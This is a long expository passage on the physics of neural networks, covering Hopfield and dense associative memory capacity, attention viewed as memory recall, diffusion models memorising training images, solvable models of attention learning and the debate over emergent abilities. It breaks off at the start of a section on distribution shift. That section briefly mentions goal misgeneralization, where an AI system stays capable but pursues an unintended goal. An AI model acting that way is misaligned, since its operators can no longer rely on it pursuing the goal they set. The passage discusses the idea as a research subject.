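An associative memory such as Hopfield's network restores a damaged pattern by updating its neurons to lower an energy function. Its weights stay fixed during this process, whereas training changes a network's weights to lower its error. Physicists now also apply the theory of such networks to attention layers and image generators. An image generator should produce new pictures, so perfect recall of a training example is a failure.

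### Why recall breaks down

Let sᵢ = ±1 be the state of neuron i, and ξᵢᵏ = ±1 its state in pattern k. For P patterns and N neurons, Hebb's rule is then

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢᵏ ξⱼᵏ, with k running from 1 to P.

Each update sets sᵢ to the sign of the summed signal hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ. Apart from a constant, the energy is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ = −(N/2) Σ mₖ²,

where mₖ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢᵏ sᵢ is the overlap between the current state and pattern k. A state that closely resembles one pattern therefore has a low energy.

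Suppose the network is exactly in pattern 1. Then

hᵢ = ξᵢ¹ + ξᵢ² m₂ + … + ξᵢᴾ m_P.

The first term is the signal, which keeps the neuron in its correct state. The others are crosstalk from the remaining patterns. Each overlap is an average of N random signs, so its typical size is 1/√N, and the sum of the P − 1 terms is roughly Gaussian with variance α = P/N. The neuron flips if the crosstalk outweighs the signal, which happens with probability Φ(−1/√α). This probability is 0.08 per cent with 0.1 patterns per neuron and 1.3 per cent with 0.2.

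This estimate, which implies that recall worsens only gradually, omits a feedback that Dehghani (2026) explains in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. Crosstalk makes some neurons flip. Because crosstalk flips these neurons, they bring the state closer to the other patterns, which increases the crosstalk for the other neurons. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) included this effect in a replica calculation in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*. Up to α ≈ 0.138, the errors settle at a low level. At that limit, about 1.5 per cent of the neurons are wrong, and the variance of the crosstalk is about 1.5 times the simple estimate. Above it, the equations have no solution with a positive overlap, so recall fails abruptly. Dehghani reports that replica symmetry breaking changes the limit only from 0.1379 to 0.1382.

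The calculation also resolved an apparent contradiction with other researchers' proof that patterns are exactly stable only if P is below N/(2 log N), which is about 540 patterns for 10,000 neurons. Amit and colleagues showed that a network of this size can hold about 1,380 patterns if one accepts a few wrong neurons in each. Below α ≈ 0.051, the memories are the lowest-energy states. Between 0.051 and 0.138, spin-glass states unrelated to any pattern have lower energies, but recall still works because high energy barriers surround the memories.

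Some energy minima are mixtures of stored patterns. If each neuron takes the majority value of three patterns, the resulting state has an overlap of ½ with each of them. Its energy is about −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a single pattern, and it can be stable when the network stores few patterns.

### Steeper energies

In Hopfield's energy, many small overlaps can outweigh one large one because the energy only squares them. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield proposed dense associative memories, which replace the square with a steeper function F:

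E = −Σ F(Σ ξᵢᵏ sᵢ),

where the inner sum runs over neurons and the outer one over patterns. If F(x) = xᵖ, the neurons interact in groups of p instead of in pairs. Gardner had already analysed such networks in 1987.

The signal-to-noise argument gives an estimate of how much this helps. When the network is in pattern 1, the inner sum is N for that pattern and about √N in size for each of the others. Flipping one neuron changes each sum by 2, so the term for pattern 1 raises the energy by about 2pNᵖ⁻¹. The term for each other pattern changes the energy by a random amount of order N^((p−1)/2), and together these terms change it by about √P times as much. Signal and noise are therefore comparable when P is of order Nᵖ⁻¹. If every neuron of a pattern has to be right, the limit on P is lower by a factor of order log N. The first three rows of the table use Dehghani's formula for this stricter requirement.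 The last row uses a 2017 theorem by Mete Demircigil and colleagues for F(x) = exp(x).

| Function F | Growth of capacity | Error-free patterns for N = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x² (Hopfield) | N | 72 |
| x³ | N² | 24,000 |
| x⁴ | N³ | 4.8 million |
| exp(x) | 2^(N/2) | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

The extra capacity requires more storage. A network with interactions among p neurons has about Nᵖ/p! couplings, while Nᵖ⁻¹ patterns contain Nᵖ bits, so the number of bits per coupling does not grow with N. With the exponential function, the network has to keep a list of all the patterns and compare its state with each of them. A huge number of patterns can be stable at the same time, but they are not compressed into a small network.

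### Exponential capacity from the random energy model

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated the capacity for neurons with continuous values. The state is now a vector x with N entries, the patterns are vectors ξᵏ with a squared length of about N, and the energy is

E(x) = ½|x|² − (1/λ) log Σ exp(λ x·ξᵏ).

There are P = exp(cN) patterns. The calculation of the largest possible c uses the random energy model, a simplified spin glass that Derrida introduced in 1980. In this model, every arrangement of the spins has an independent random energy.

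For patterns with Gaussian entries the argument is short. At x = ξ¹, pattern 1 contributes exp(λN) to the sum inside the logarithm. For every other pattern, the scalar product divided by N is a random number ε, typically of size 1/√N. Since there are exponentially many patterns, some have a much larger ε. About exp(N(c − ε²/2)) patterns have a value near ε, and beyond ε = √(2c) there are none. These numbers correspond to the energies of the random energy model, and λ to an inverse temperature. The combined contribution of the other patterns is exp(NM), where M is the maximum of

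c − ε²/2 + λε over all ε up to √(2c).

If M is less than λ, pattern 1 dominates and the network can retrieve it. If λ is at least 1, the maximum at the threshold lies at the upper end, ε = √(2c), where a few of the closest patterns outweigh the rest. Physicists call this condensation, the glass phase of the random energy model. The condition for retrieval is then √(2c) < 1, or c < ½.

This threshold applies to a typical pattern. Retrieving every pattern is harder because, among exponentially many Gaussian patterns, some are unusually short. Lucibello and Mézard showed that it is possible at least up to c = (log 2)/4 ≈ 0.17, and simulations gave values close to this bound. If N = 100, a typical pattern is retrievable among about 5 × 10²¹, but the guarantee for all patterns covers only about 34 million. If all patterns have the same length, the two thresholds coincide, and the capacity grows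 without limit as λ increases, though the basins of attraction shrink. (A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to a pattern.)

Well below capacity, the basins are very large. For N = 1,000 and a million patterns, the formula predicts that a random starting point up to about 80 degrees from a pattern leads to that pattern in one step. Lucibello and Mézard could not follow recall over several steps. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) follows it for Hopfield's network and for polynomial energies, but the exponential case remains open.

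### One step of recall as attention

The slope of the energy at x is x − Σ pₖ ξᵏ, where the weights pₖ are proportional to exp(λ x·ξᵏ) and add up to 1. Subtracting this slope from x gives the next state:

new x = Σ pₖ ξᵏ.

The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, with the most weight on those most similar to x. With 1,000 patterns, if λ x·ξᵏ is larger by 10 for one pattern than for all the others, that pattern receives 96 per cent of the weight.

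Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, pointed out that an attention layer performs the same calculation. For each item of a sequence, such as a word, the layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The output for an item is a weighted average of all the values vⱼ, with weights proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in the query. If the keys and the values are both the stored patterns, the query is the state x, and λ = 1/√d, the output equals the result of one step of recall.

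Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeated steps converge to stationary points of the energy. These can lie near a single pattern, near the average of a few similar ones or near the average of all of them. If a pattern is well separated from the rest, one step retrieves it with exponentially small error. They also proved that the capacity grows exponentially with d, but the guarantee is modest for small networks. In one of their settings, with d = 75, it covers about 11 random patterns.

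Lucibello and Mézard found that with the factor 1/√d, the capacity grows as the exponential of √N instead of N. For vectors with 128 entries and a prefactor of 1, the capacity is about 82,000 patterns.

The correspondence is exact for this special case. Trained transformers differ from it in several ways:

- Their queries, keys and values come from different learned matrices. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) states the match only for a layer with a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) and no such matrices. When values differ from keys, the layer still looks something up, but the step need not lower the energy.
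- In language models, each word usually attends only to itself and earlier words. *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks* (2024) therefore compares attention with a Hopfield network whose interactions are asymmetric, and the proof that the energy never rises does not cover such networks.
- A transformer takes one step per layer and then applies other operations and a new layer with different weights. It does not repeat the same step until it reaches a valley.

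The patterns in this comparison are also the items of the current input. The capacity formulas therefore describe how many input items an attention layer could tell apart, not how many facts or training texts a model has memorised in its weights. Ramsauer and colleagues report that, in trained models, heads in the first layers mostly average over the whole input and those in higher layers over parts of it. This is weak evidence that transformers work as associative memories, because one can measure how widely heads spread their attention weights without any theory of memory.

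### From memory to learning in the Italian groups

Barra, Agliari and their co-authors in Rome and elsewhere have worked mainly on the relation between Hopfield networks and restricted Boltzmann machines. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a visible layer v, which represents the data, and a hidden layer h, with connections only between the layers. It assigns each joint state a probability proportional to exp(β Σ Jᵢᵏ vᵢ hₖ), multiplied by a separate distribution for each unit. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) describes a case in which the two models are the same. If h is a standard Gaussian, the average of exp(ah) is exp(a²/2). Averaging over Gaussian hidden units therefore leaves squared weighted sums of the visible units in the exponent, as in Hopfield's energy. Each hidden unit then corresponds to one stored pattern, whose entries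 are the unit's weights. In 2012 Barra and three colleagues used this equivalence to transfer results between the two fields.

Unlearning is a way to remove false memories. In 1983 Hopfield and two colleagues let a network run from random states and made each state it settled into slightly less stable. Such runs often end in mixtures or other spurious states, so repeating the procedure mostly removes those. In 2019 Alberto Fachechi, Agliari and Barra combined unlearning with strengthening the true patterns in *Dreaming neural networks*. When this "sleep" phase is extended indefinitely, their rule cancels the crosstalk between patterns and raises the capacity from 0.14 to 1 pattern per neuron, which according to the paper is the maximum for symmetric weights.

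The Rome group has also studied networks that receive only noisy examples of a pattern. Suppose each entry of an example agrees with the original with probability (1 + r)/2. The average of M examples is then r times the original plus noise of variance (1 − r²)/M, so M has to be well above (1 − r²)/r². If 40 per cent of the entries are wrong (r = 0.2), M has to be well above 24. With enough examples, the energy has a valley at the original, even though the network never received it. The estimate of M assumes the examples are labelled by pattern. Agliari, Barra and colleagues also calculated thresholds for unlabelled examples.

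In Milan, Lucibello and Malatesta, with Matteo Negri and two others, found a similar transition for structured patterns in *Storage and learning phase transitions in the random-features Hopfield model* (2023). They built each pattern as a random combination of D hidden features, much as in the hidden manifold model, and stored the patterns with Hebb's rule. With few patterns, the network retrieves them as usual. With enough patterns relative to D, it develops valleys at the features, although no stored pattern is a feature. In 2024 the group found that the network can also develop valleys at combinations of features that it never stored. Mixtures like these make recall unreliable in Hopfield's original setting, but here they represent valid new examples.

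Thériault, who worked in Pisa with Daniele Tantari of Bologna, applied the teacher-student model to dense memories. The teacher is a dense Hopfield network that generates data, and the student is trained to recover the teacher's patterns. When the student matches the teacher, learning succeeds in exactly the region where a dense network storing random patterns is in its spin-glass phase. In that phase the network does not settle on any single stored pattern, but if the patterns are examples with a common origin, its state can still reveal what they share. Thériault also found that a Boltzmann machine with more hidden units than its teacher uses only some of them to learn the teacher's weights.

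In *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, Thériault and Tantari (2025) study a model that sorts data into clusters, each with a learned prototype. After training on MNIST, the prototypes are recognisable digits. Thériault and Tantari found that the solution of a small network is a saddle point of a larger one, where moving in some directions still lowers the loss. They therefore trained a small network first and then split its units to lower the loss further, which greatly reduced the computation needed for training.

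### When a diffusion model recalls its training data

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Their training starts from real images x₁, …, xₙ with d pixel values each. A noisy version of image k at time t is

y = e⁻ᵗ xₖ + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) z,

where z is Gaussian noise. At large t only noise is left. A network learns the score, the direction in which the probability of noisy images increases fastest. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and follows the score back to t = 0.

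If the network fits its training data perfectly, generating an image amounts to recalling a training image. The best guess for the original of a noisy image y is then an average of the training images xₖ, weighted in proportion to exp(−|y − e⁻ᵗxₖ|²/(2(1 − e⁻²ᵗ))). When all training images have the same length, these weights are proportional to exp(λ y·xₖ) with λ = e⁻ᵗ/(1 − e⁻²ᵗ), exactly as in a dense associative memory. As the noise falls, λ rises, from 0.05 at t = 3 to 5 at t = 0.1, and eventually one training image receives all the weight.

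In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, including Mézard (2024), analysed this process for large n and d and found three regimes. At first the image is practically random. At the speciation time it begins to settle into one of the main classes in the data, such as pandas or seashores. Later, at the collapse time, it begins to converge on a single training image, which it reproduces at t = 0.

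Speciation occurs when the differences between classes emerge from the noise. If Λ is the variance of the data along their most variable direction, the signal in that direction has variance Λe⁻²ᵗ and the noise has a variance close to 1. They are equal at

t_S = ½ log Λ.

To test this, Biroli and colleagues interrupted the generation of an image at time t, made two copies and continued each with different random noise. On five image collections with two classes each, the probability that both copies ended in the same class rose from one half to one around the predicted time. The predicted times ranged from 0.56 for tiny ImageNet pictures to 2.05 for larger pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects.

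One can find the collapse time by comparing volumes. Around each training image, the noise fills a ball whose volume is proportional to (1 − e⁻²ᵗ)^(d/2). If the pixels are independent with variance σ², the noisy versions of all possible images fill a volume proportional to (1 − e⁻²ᵗ + σ²e⁻²ᵗ)^(d/2). As long as the n balls together cover this volume, the process cannot tell which training image it is near. The two volumes are equal at

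t_C = ½ log(1 + σ²/(n^(2/d) − 1)).

The collapse is a glass transition in the random energy model, with the training images as the low-energy states. With d = 1,024 and σ = 1, delaying it until t = 0.1 would require about 10³⁸⁰ images. Real images have far fewer independent dimensions, but the number of images needed still grows exponentially with the dimension. For real data, Biroli and colleagues estimated the volumes from the entropy of the noisy images. The resulting collapse times agreed well with experiments, which used only 200 images from LSUN or 2,000 from ImageNet so that the network could memorise them.

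Later work found the same regimes in other models. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) confirms them for discrete data, and *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that linking two kinds of data splits the speciation time into two separate times.

### Why most training runs stop in time

In practice, diffusion models produce new images with far smaller training sets than this theory requires, so they cannot have learned the exact score of their training data. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, again including Biroli and Mézard, attribute this mainly to the length of training. They trained a standard image network with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as memorised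 if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

The generated images stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorised images appeared only after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training photographs, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two times, the network generated good new faces, and this window grows linearly with n. By these figures, there is no such window with about 330 photographs or fewer.

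The time before memorization still grew in proportion to n when Bonnaire and colleagues used all the photographs in every training step. After a given number of steps, every photograph had then been used equally often, whatever the size of the set. This ruled out the explanation that memorization takes longer with a larger set because training uses each photograph less often. Doubling the width of a network's layers halved both the time it took to learn and the time before it memorized.

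They explain the delay with a solvable model, a network with fixed random features that learns the score of Gaussian data. Its training equations are linear, so each part of the solution develops at its own speed, set by an eigenvalue of a matrix. For large networks and data sets, the eigenvalues form two separate groups. The large ones correspond to the smooth part of the score, which the network learns quickly and which is the same for any training set from the same source. The small ones correspond to the sharp peaks around individual training examples, which take a time proportional to n to learn. If n is so large that the network cannot represent the peaks, it never memorises, however long it trains.

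The experiments cover networks with 1 to 16 million weights, trained with stochastic gradient descent. Most developers use Adam, which produced the same two stages on artificial data, but after far fewer steps. The results are also averages over generated images. A picture that occurs many times in a training set counts more in the training error, so a network could memorise it long before the average picture. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the commercial-scale generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images.

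## Attention, in-context learning and emergence in solvable models

The comparison with associative memory describes what an attention layer computes once its weights are set. Since 2024, physicists in Lausanne and elsewhere have calculated how such a layer learns its weights from data, often using teacher-student models in which the teacher is also an attention layer. Some of these models change abruptly as the amount of data grows. The physicists relate this to emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as data, model size or training time increases.

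### Attention on three words

Take the sentence "cats chase mice". To process "chase", an attention layer takes the scalar product of that word's query vector with every word's key vector and divides it by √d, where d is their length. Suppose the resulting scores are 2 for "cats", 0 for "chase" itself and 1 for "mice". The layer takes the exponential of each score, which gives 7.4, 1 and 2.7, and divides by their sum, 11.1. This operation is the softmax function. The new vector for "chase" is then

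0.67 v(cats) + 0.09 v(chase) + 0.24 v(mice),

where v stands for the values. The layer does the same for the other two words, so the sentence has a 3 × 3 table of attention weights in which each row adds up to 1.

Word order doesn't affect this calculation. "Mice chase cats" gives the same scores and the same new vector for "chase" as "cats chase mice". Many transformers therefore add a vector encoding each word's position to the word's own vector. A layer can then attend by meaning, such as from a verb to nouns for animals, or by position, such as from every word to the one before it.

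### From position to meaning

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, calculated which of the two a layer learns. The paper comes from Krzakala's and Zdeborová's laboratories. Its sentences have two words, x₁ and x₂, each a list of d random Gaussian numbers. The teacher replaces each word with a weighted average of both, using the table of weights

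(1 − ω) softmax(s) + ωA, with sₐᵦ = (w*·xₐ)(w*·xᵦ)/d.

The first term depends on the words themselves, and the second only on their positions, because A is a fixed table of weights. In the main example, A gives each word a weight of 60 per cent on itself and 40 per cent on the other word. The parameter ω sets the mixture of the two terms, from purely semantic at 0 to purely positional at 1.

The student is an attention layer with scores

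(w·(xₐ + pₐ))(w·(xᵦ + pᵦ))/d,

where p₁ is a list of ones and p₂ a list of minus ones. A real layer has large separate matrices for queries and keys. Here one vector w does the work of both, which makes the layer low-rank, and the values are simply the inputs. Training minimises the squared error on n sentences plus a penalty on large weights.

Two order parameters describe the result in the high-dimensional limit. The overlap θ between w and w* measures semantic learning, and the overlap m between w and p₁ measures positional learning. Cui and colleagues found two relevant minima of the training loss, a positional one with m > 0 and θ = 0 and a semantic one with θ > 0 and m = 0. The positional minimum has the lower loss when the sample ratio n/d is below a critical value α_c, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it. Both overlaps of the best solution therefore jump at α_c. A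 larger ω raises α_c because it makes the semantic part of the task harder to detect.

Cui and colleagues also compare the attention layer with a simpler student, a linear layer that has one adjustable number for each pair of positions and cannot use meaning. In the main example, the linear layer has a lower error than the attention layer as long as the attention layer relies on position. The attention layer overtakes it only at a second threshold, which was never below α_c in the cases they examined.

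The calculation shows which minimum is lowest, but training may not find it. Gradient descent agreed well with the theory at d = 1,000, but only when it started near p₁ for the positional solution or at the teacher's weights for the semantic one. From random weights, it could end in either of these minima or get stuck in another. The derivation also assumes, without proof, that a version of AMP converges.

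### Deeper and wider layers

*Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to several layers. Each attention layer turns every word into a combination of the words in the same sentence, so after any number of layers each word is still a combination of the original words. The coefficients depend on the input only through its projections onto the layers' weight vectors. With two words and two layers of one weight vector each, there are four projections, however large the dimension d is. A deep attention network is thus a multi-index model applied to a sequence, and most of the existing theory of such models applies to it, including AMP and its state evolution.

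With two layers, the network's weights become learnable in two stages. Below 0.14 sentences per dimension, AMP learns nothing. Between 0.14 and 0.79, it partly recovers the weights of the second layer, and above 0.79 those of the first layer as well. AMP appears to be optimal here, so there is no sign of a hard phase. With three layers, it again learns the last layer first, then the other two together.

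The same order appears during training. When Troiani and colleagues trained the two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent, it began to learn the first layer only when it had almost finished learning the second. When they trained a transformer with two attention layers to classify real questions, learning again happened in stages, but the first layer settled before the second.

In both of these models, the width of the query and key matrices stays fixed as d grows, but in practice it is often comparable to d. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its teacher has a d × r matrix W, with r proportional to d, and the score for two words is essentially xₐᵀSxᵦ, where S is proportional to WWᵀ. The student has to recover S, which takes a number of sentences proportional to d².

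In each round, AMP produces an estimate that behaves like S plus random noise in every entry. For a single layer, physicists already knew how best to remove such noise, by keeping the eigenvectors of the noisy matrix and correcting its eigenvalues. With several layers, AMP has to separate several matrices whose noisy versions are mixed together. No exact solution to that problem is known, so the explicit thresholds cover only one layer.

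For softmax attention and sentences of T words, perfect recovery becomes possible at

n [T(T + 1)/2 − 1] = d²(ρ − ρ²/2), with ρ = r/d ≤ 1.

The right-hand side is the number of independent entries in S, as in the network of squared units that Maillard, Troiani and colleagues solved. The bracket is the amount of information in one sentence. A symmetric table of scores for T words has T(T + 1)/2 different entries, one of which can't be recovered from the softmax weights because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged. With d = 1,000 and r = 500, recovery takes 187,500 sentences of two words or about 6,900 of ten.

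If the teacher's output shows only which word receives the most attention, the error falls roughly as 1/n and stays above zero at any finite n/d², at least for the two-word sentences the calculation covers. For softmax, Boncoraglio and colleagues found that a single run of the optimiser Adam had a higher error than the optimal student, but averaging the matrices from many random starts matched the optimal student's error. Both methods seemed to reach perfect recovery at the optimal threshold, and nobody has yet explained why.

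The main calculations in both papers use the last layer's attention weights as labels. People who train language models have no such labels, only text. Both papers extend the mapping to networks that output vectors for words, but the thresholds above are for the easier case, where the attention weights are the labels.

### Heads that specialise and heads that copy

Transformers use several attention heads in parallel in each layer. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) first studied how the amount of data affects these heads in a real model, by training a small version of the language model BERT from scratch on fixed text data sets of different sizes. For each model, they measured how often the best head linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically. This score rose sharply over a limited range of data set sizes, and the error changed abruptly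 over the same range.

In their solvable model, the input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal made of a few hidden features. The network has to output that vector without being given its position. Each head scores the vectors by their overlap with its own weights, and the network averages the heads' outputs. As the number of sequences per dimension grows, the heads go through a phase transition and align with different features. If the features differ in strength, the transitions happen one after another, from the strongest feature to the weakest.

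With little data and a small weight penalty, the heads can also differ because each fits chance patterns in the training set, without having learned any separate features. Seeing two heads attend to different words therefore does not by itself show that they have useful, distinct functions. The theory assumes replica symmetry, which nobody has proved for this non-convex problem, but simulations with d = 2,000 support it.

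*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) applies a Bayesian calculation to an attention head that learns to copy an item from its input. With softmax attention, two solutions compete, and the head jumps straight to copying once there are enough examples. With linear attention, which omits the exponential and the normalisation, the head first goes through a continuous transition to averaging over the input, which is already partly useful, and then gradually learns to copy. Whether an ability appears suddenly can therefore depend on the architecture, even when the task is the same.

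### Learning a task from the input

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing the model's weights. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a case in which each input contains ℓ examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a linear rule, y = w·x plus noise, and then a new x without its y. The vector w is the task, and it stays the same within an input but can differ between inputs.

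Apart from a small extra term, their linear attention layer predicts

ŷ = xᵀ Γ (d/ℓ) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where Γ is a d × d matrix that the layer learns in training. The sum is Hebb's rule again, applied this time to the examples in the input. With many examples it approximates w, so a layer with Γ equal to the identity matrix could solve any task. The question is whether training leads to such a Γ if the training data contain only k different tasks.

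Lu and colleagues compared the error on new tasks with the error on the training tasks. When the inputs and the training set are both very large and there is little noise, the difference is

1 − k/d for k < d, and 0 for k > d.

The reason is that fewer than d task vectors cannot span all d dimensions, so training does not determine how Γ acts in the remaining directions. With k training tasks, an average of 1 − k/d of a new task's squared length lies in those directions, and the layer misses that part. For d = 1,000 and k = 400, it misses 60 per cent. A pure memoriser, which stores all the training tasks and estimates which of them applies, would need a number of tasks exponential in d to do well on new ones.

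This transition from memorising tasks to solving new ones is a kink in a curve rather than a jump, and the kink is smoothed out for inputs of realistic length. Small non-linear transformers, with d between 20 and 80, had a similar transition at a slightly smaller number of tasks. The theory also predicts a double-descent peak when the number of training inputs equals d², the number of weights in Γ. The transformers also had this peak, at a number of inputs that grew roughly as d². Lu and colleagues do not expect the peak in large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once.

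The in-context result comes from Harvard and the Perimeter Institute in Canada, not from the European groups. The work was funded mostly by American sources and aimed to explain an experiment by Raventós and three colleagues. It uses random matrix theory, and some steps are not rigorous. There are personal links to the European groups, however. Yue Lu had earlier worked with Krzakala and Zdeborová on proofs for convex training, and Hugo Cui moved from Lausanne to Harvard. The positional-semantic transition, both models of deeper and wider attention, and the theory of specialised heads all come from Lausanne.

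### Simple word statistics first

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace, Goldt and colleagues in Trieste studied the order in which a transformer learns the statistics of real text. To separate relations between two words from relations among three or more that pairs alone do not explain, they built "clones" of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each clone is an artificial text that reproduces the original's word relations only for groups of up to a certain number of words.

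They generated the clones with a simplified kind of attention whose weights do not depend on the input. A network of n such layers, with squaring between them, can represent relations among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 words, so one layer captures pairs, two capture triples and three capture groups of up to five.

They then trained an ordinary transformer with four attention blocks to fill in missing words in the original text, and tested it on the clones. For about 20 passes through the data, its error was nearly the same on all the clones. It stopped improving after about 60 passes on the clones with only simple relations but kept improving on those with complex relations, so it had learned simple statistics first.

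The simplified network learned in steps when trained on artificial data with relations among four words. Its error plateaued at the lowest value possible using relations between pairs of words, then at the lowest possible using triples, before falling further. The last layer changed first, as in the theory of Troiani and colleagues. Rende and colleagues attribute this to the connections that let the input bypass earlier layers. These connections allow the last layer to learn pairs on its own, while the first layer contributes nothing until the last has begun to learn.

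### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues started the debate about emergence in language models with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They measured size by the amount of computation used in training or the number of weights. GPT-3, for example, had almost no success at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until it reached 13 billion weights. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, models performed at chance until Google's PaLM reached 540 billion weights.

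In 2023 three Stanford computer scientists, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 33 and then 77 per cent. A score that counts only perfect answers therefore makes steady progress look like a sudden jump. When the three gave credit for partly correct digits, models improved gradually with size, according to Quanta Magazine.

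Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that models assigned a rising probability to the right answers while their scores stayed at chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur in multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers. This reply is incomplete, because a multiple-choice score is also all or nothing. A model's probability for the right option can rise for a long time before that option becomes the most probable and the score improves.

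Later experiments used continuous scores and still found abrupt changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two large collections of exam questions, the probability of the right answer begins to rise only when the model's general prediction error falls below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random starting point. In tests on addition, these models fall into separate groups of good and bad performers, even under a continuous score. Someone who trains only one model of each size can therefore mistake a change in the odds of success for a threshold.

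Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right about many reported jumps, but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that some jumps come from averaging over a mixture of tasks. The dispute is also partly about the definition of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under one score and gradually under another.

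### Whether the solvable models show emergence

Cui and colleagues gave emergence as one motivation for the positional-semantic model. They wrote that nobody knew whether new mechanisms appear in language models through a fast but smooth change or at a sharp boundary between two regimes. Zdeborová told Quanta Magazine that the result was "a baby step" towards understanding how large models can suddenly do arithmetic or answer questions in Greek.

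| Model | What changes | Along which axis | How it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues | Attention by position gives way to attention by meaning | Data | Jump in the best solution |
| Troiani and colleagues | Layers become learnable one after another | Data, and training time | Separate thresholds |
| Boncoraglio and colleagues, softmax | Recovery of the attention matrix becomes perfect | Data | Error reaches zero at a threshold |
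| Catteau and colleagues | Heads align with different features | Data | One or more phase transitions |
| *Phase Transitions in Attention*, softmax | A head starts to copy | Data | Jump |
| Lu and colleagues | The layer solves tasks that were not in its training data | Number of training tasks | Kink |
| Rende and colleagues, artificial data | The network learns relations among more words | Training time | Plateaus and drops |

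The objection about scoring does not apply to the jump in the positional-semantic model. The overlaps θ and m and the squared error are all continuous measures, and θ still goes from zero to a positive value at α_c. The best solution for an attention layer can therefore change abruptly as data increase, whatever score one chooses.

The comparison is weaker on the choice of axis. Wei and colleagues plotted abilities against computation and number of weights, and left out training set size because many of the model families they compared used a fixed amount of data. No model in the table gets larger while its task stays the same. Data may still be the relevant quantity in some real cases. In the same survey, Gopher and Chinchilla both exceeded chance on a broad exam benchmark after the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla had only a quarter as many weights, which implies that it had trained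 on about four times as much text. The number of weights alone therefore did not determine when the ability appeared.

Training time is easier to connect with the amount of data. If a network sees each example only once, longer training also means more data, so a threshold in the amount of data can look like a sudden change during training. Catteau and colleagues worked out this correspondence for their specialised heads. They suggest that some of the stages seen in transformer training arise this way, while others come from the optimisation itself.

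The largest difference is whether the model was trained for the ability in question. GPT-3's arithmetic was surprising because its developers had trained it to predict text, not to add. In most of the solvable models, training directly minimises the error on the same task whose solution changes. The exception is the model of in-context learning, where the layer has to solve tasks that were not part of its training, but this model also has the mildest transition, a kink that appears only in a limit.

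"Baby step" is therefore a fair description. The theory gives a clear example of an abrupt change in what an attention layer learns, but it does not yet explain any of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. An engineer could not use it to forecast one either, because calculating the thresholds requires knowing the teacher and the distribution of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes forecasting a threshold from small models as an open problem.

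Physicists in Beijing have instead looked for order parameters inside real language models. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how easily documents can be told apart by their internal representations at each layer, and in how many directions the representations of words within a single document vary. In eight trained models from five families, both quantities settled in the same small region within the first few layers. In 156 untrained networks, they generally drifted away from it. Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, switched from the untrained behaviour to the trained one during training, which Song and colleagues interpret as a phase transition. Their measurements distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, which is a much coarser distinction than whether a model can add.

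## Distribution shift, spurious correlations and bias, and how they relate to goal misgeneralization

Almost all the error rates so far apply to new data from the same source as the training data. In practice the source often changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Physicists have solved several models of what can go wrong after such a change, and of students that do worse on one group of people than on another. AI safety researchers study a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

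### A proxy that reverses

Suppose a program has to decide whether a photograph shows a boat (y = +1) or a truck (y = −1), and receives two numbers. The true cue c measures the shape of the vehicle, and the proxy s measures how blue the background is. In the training photographs,

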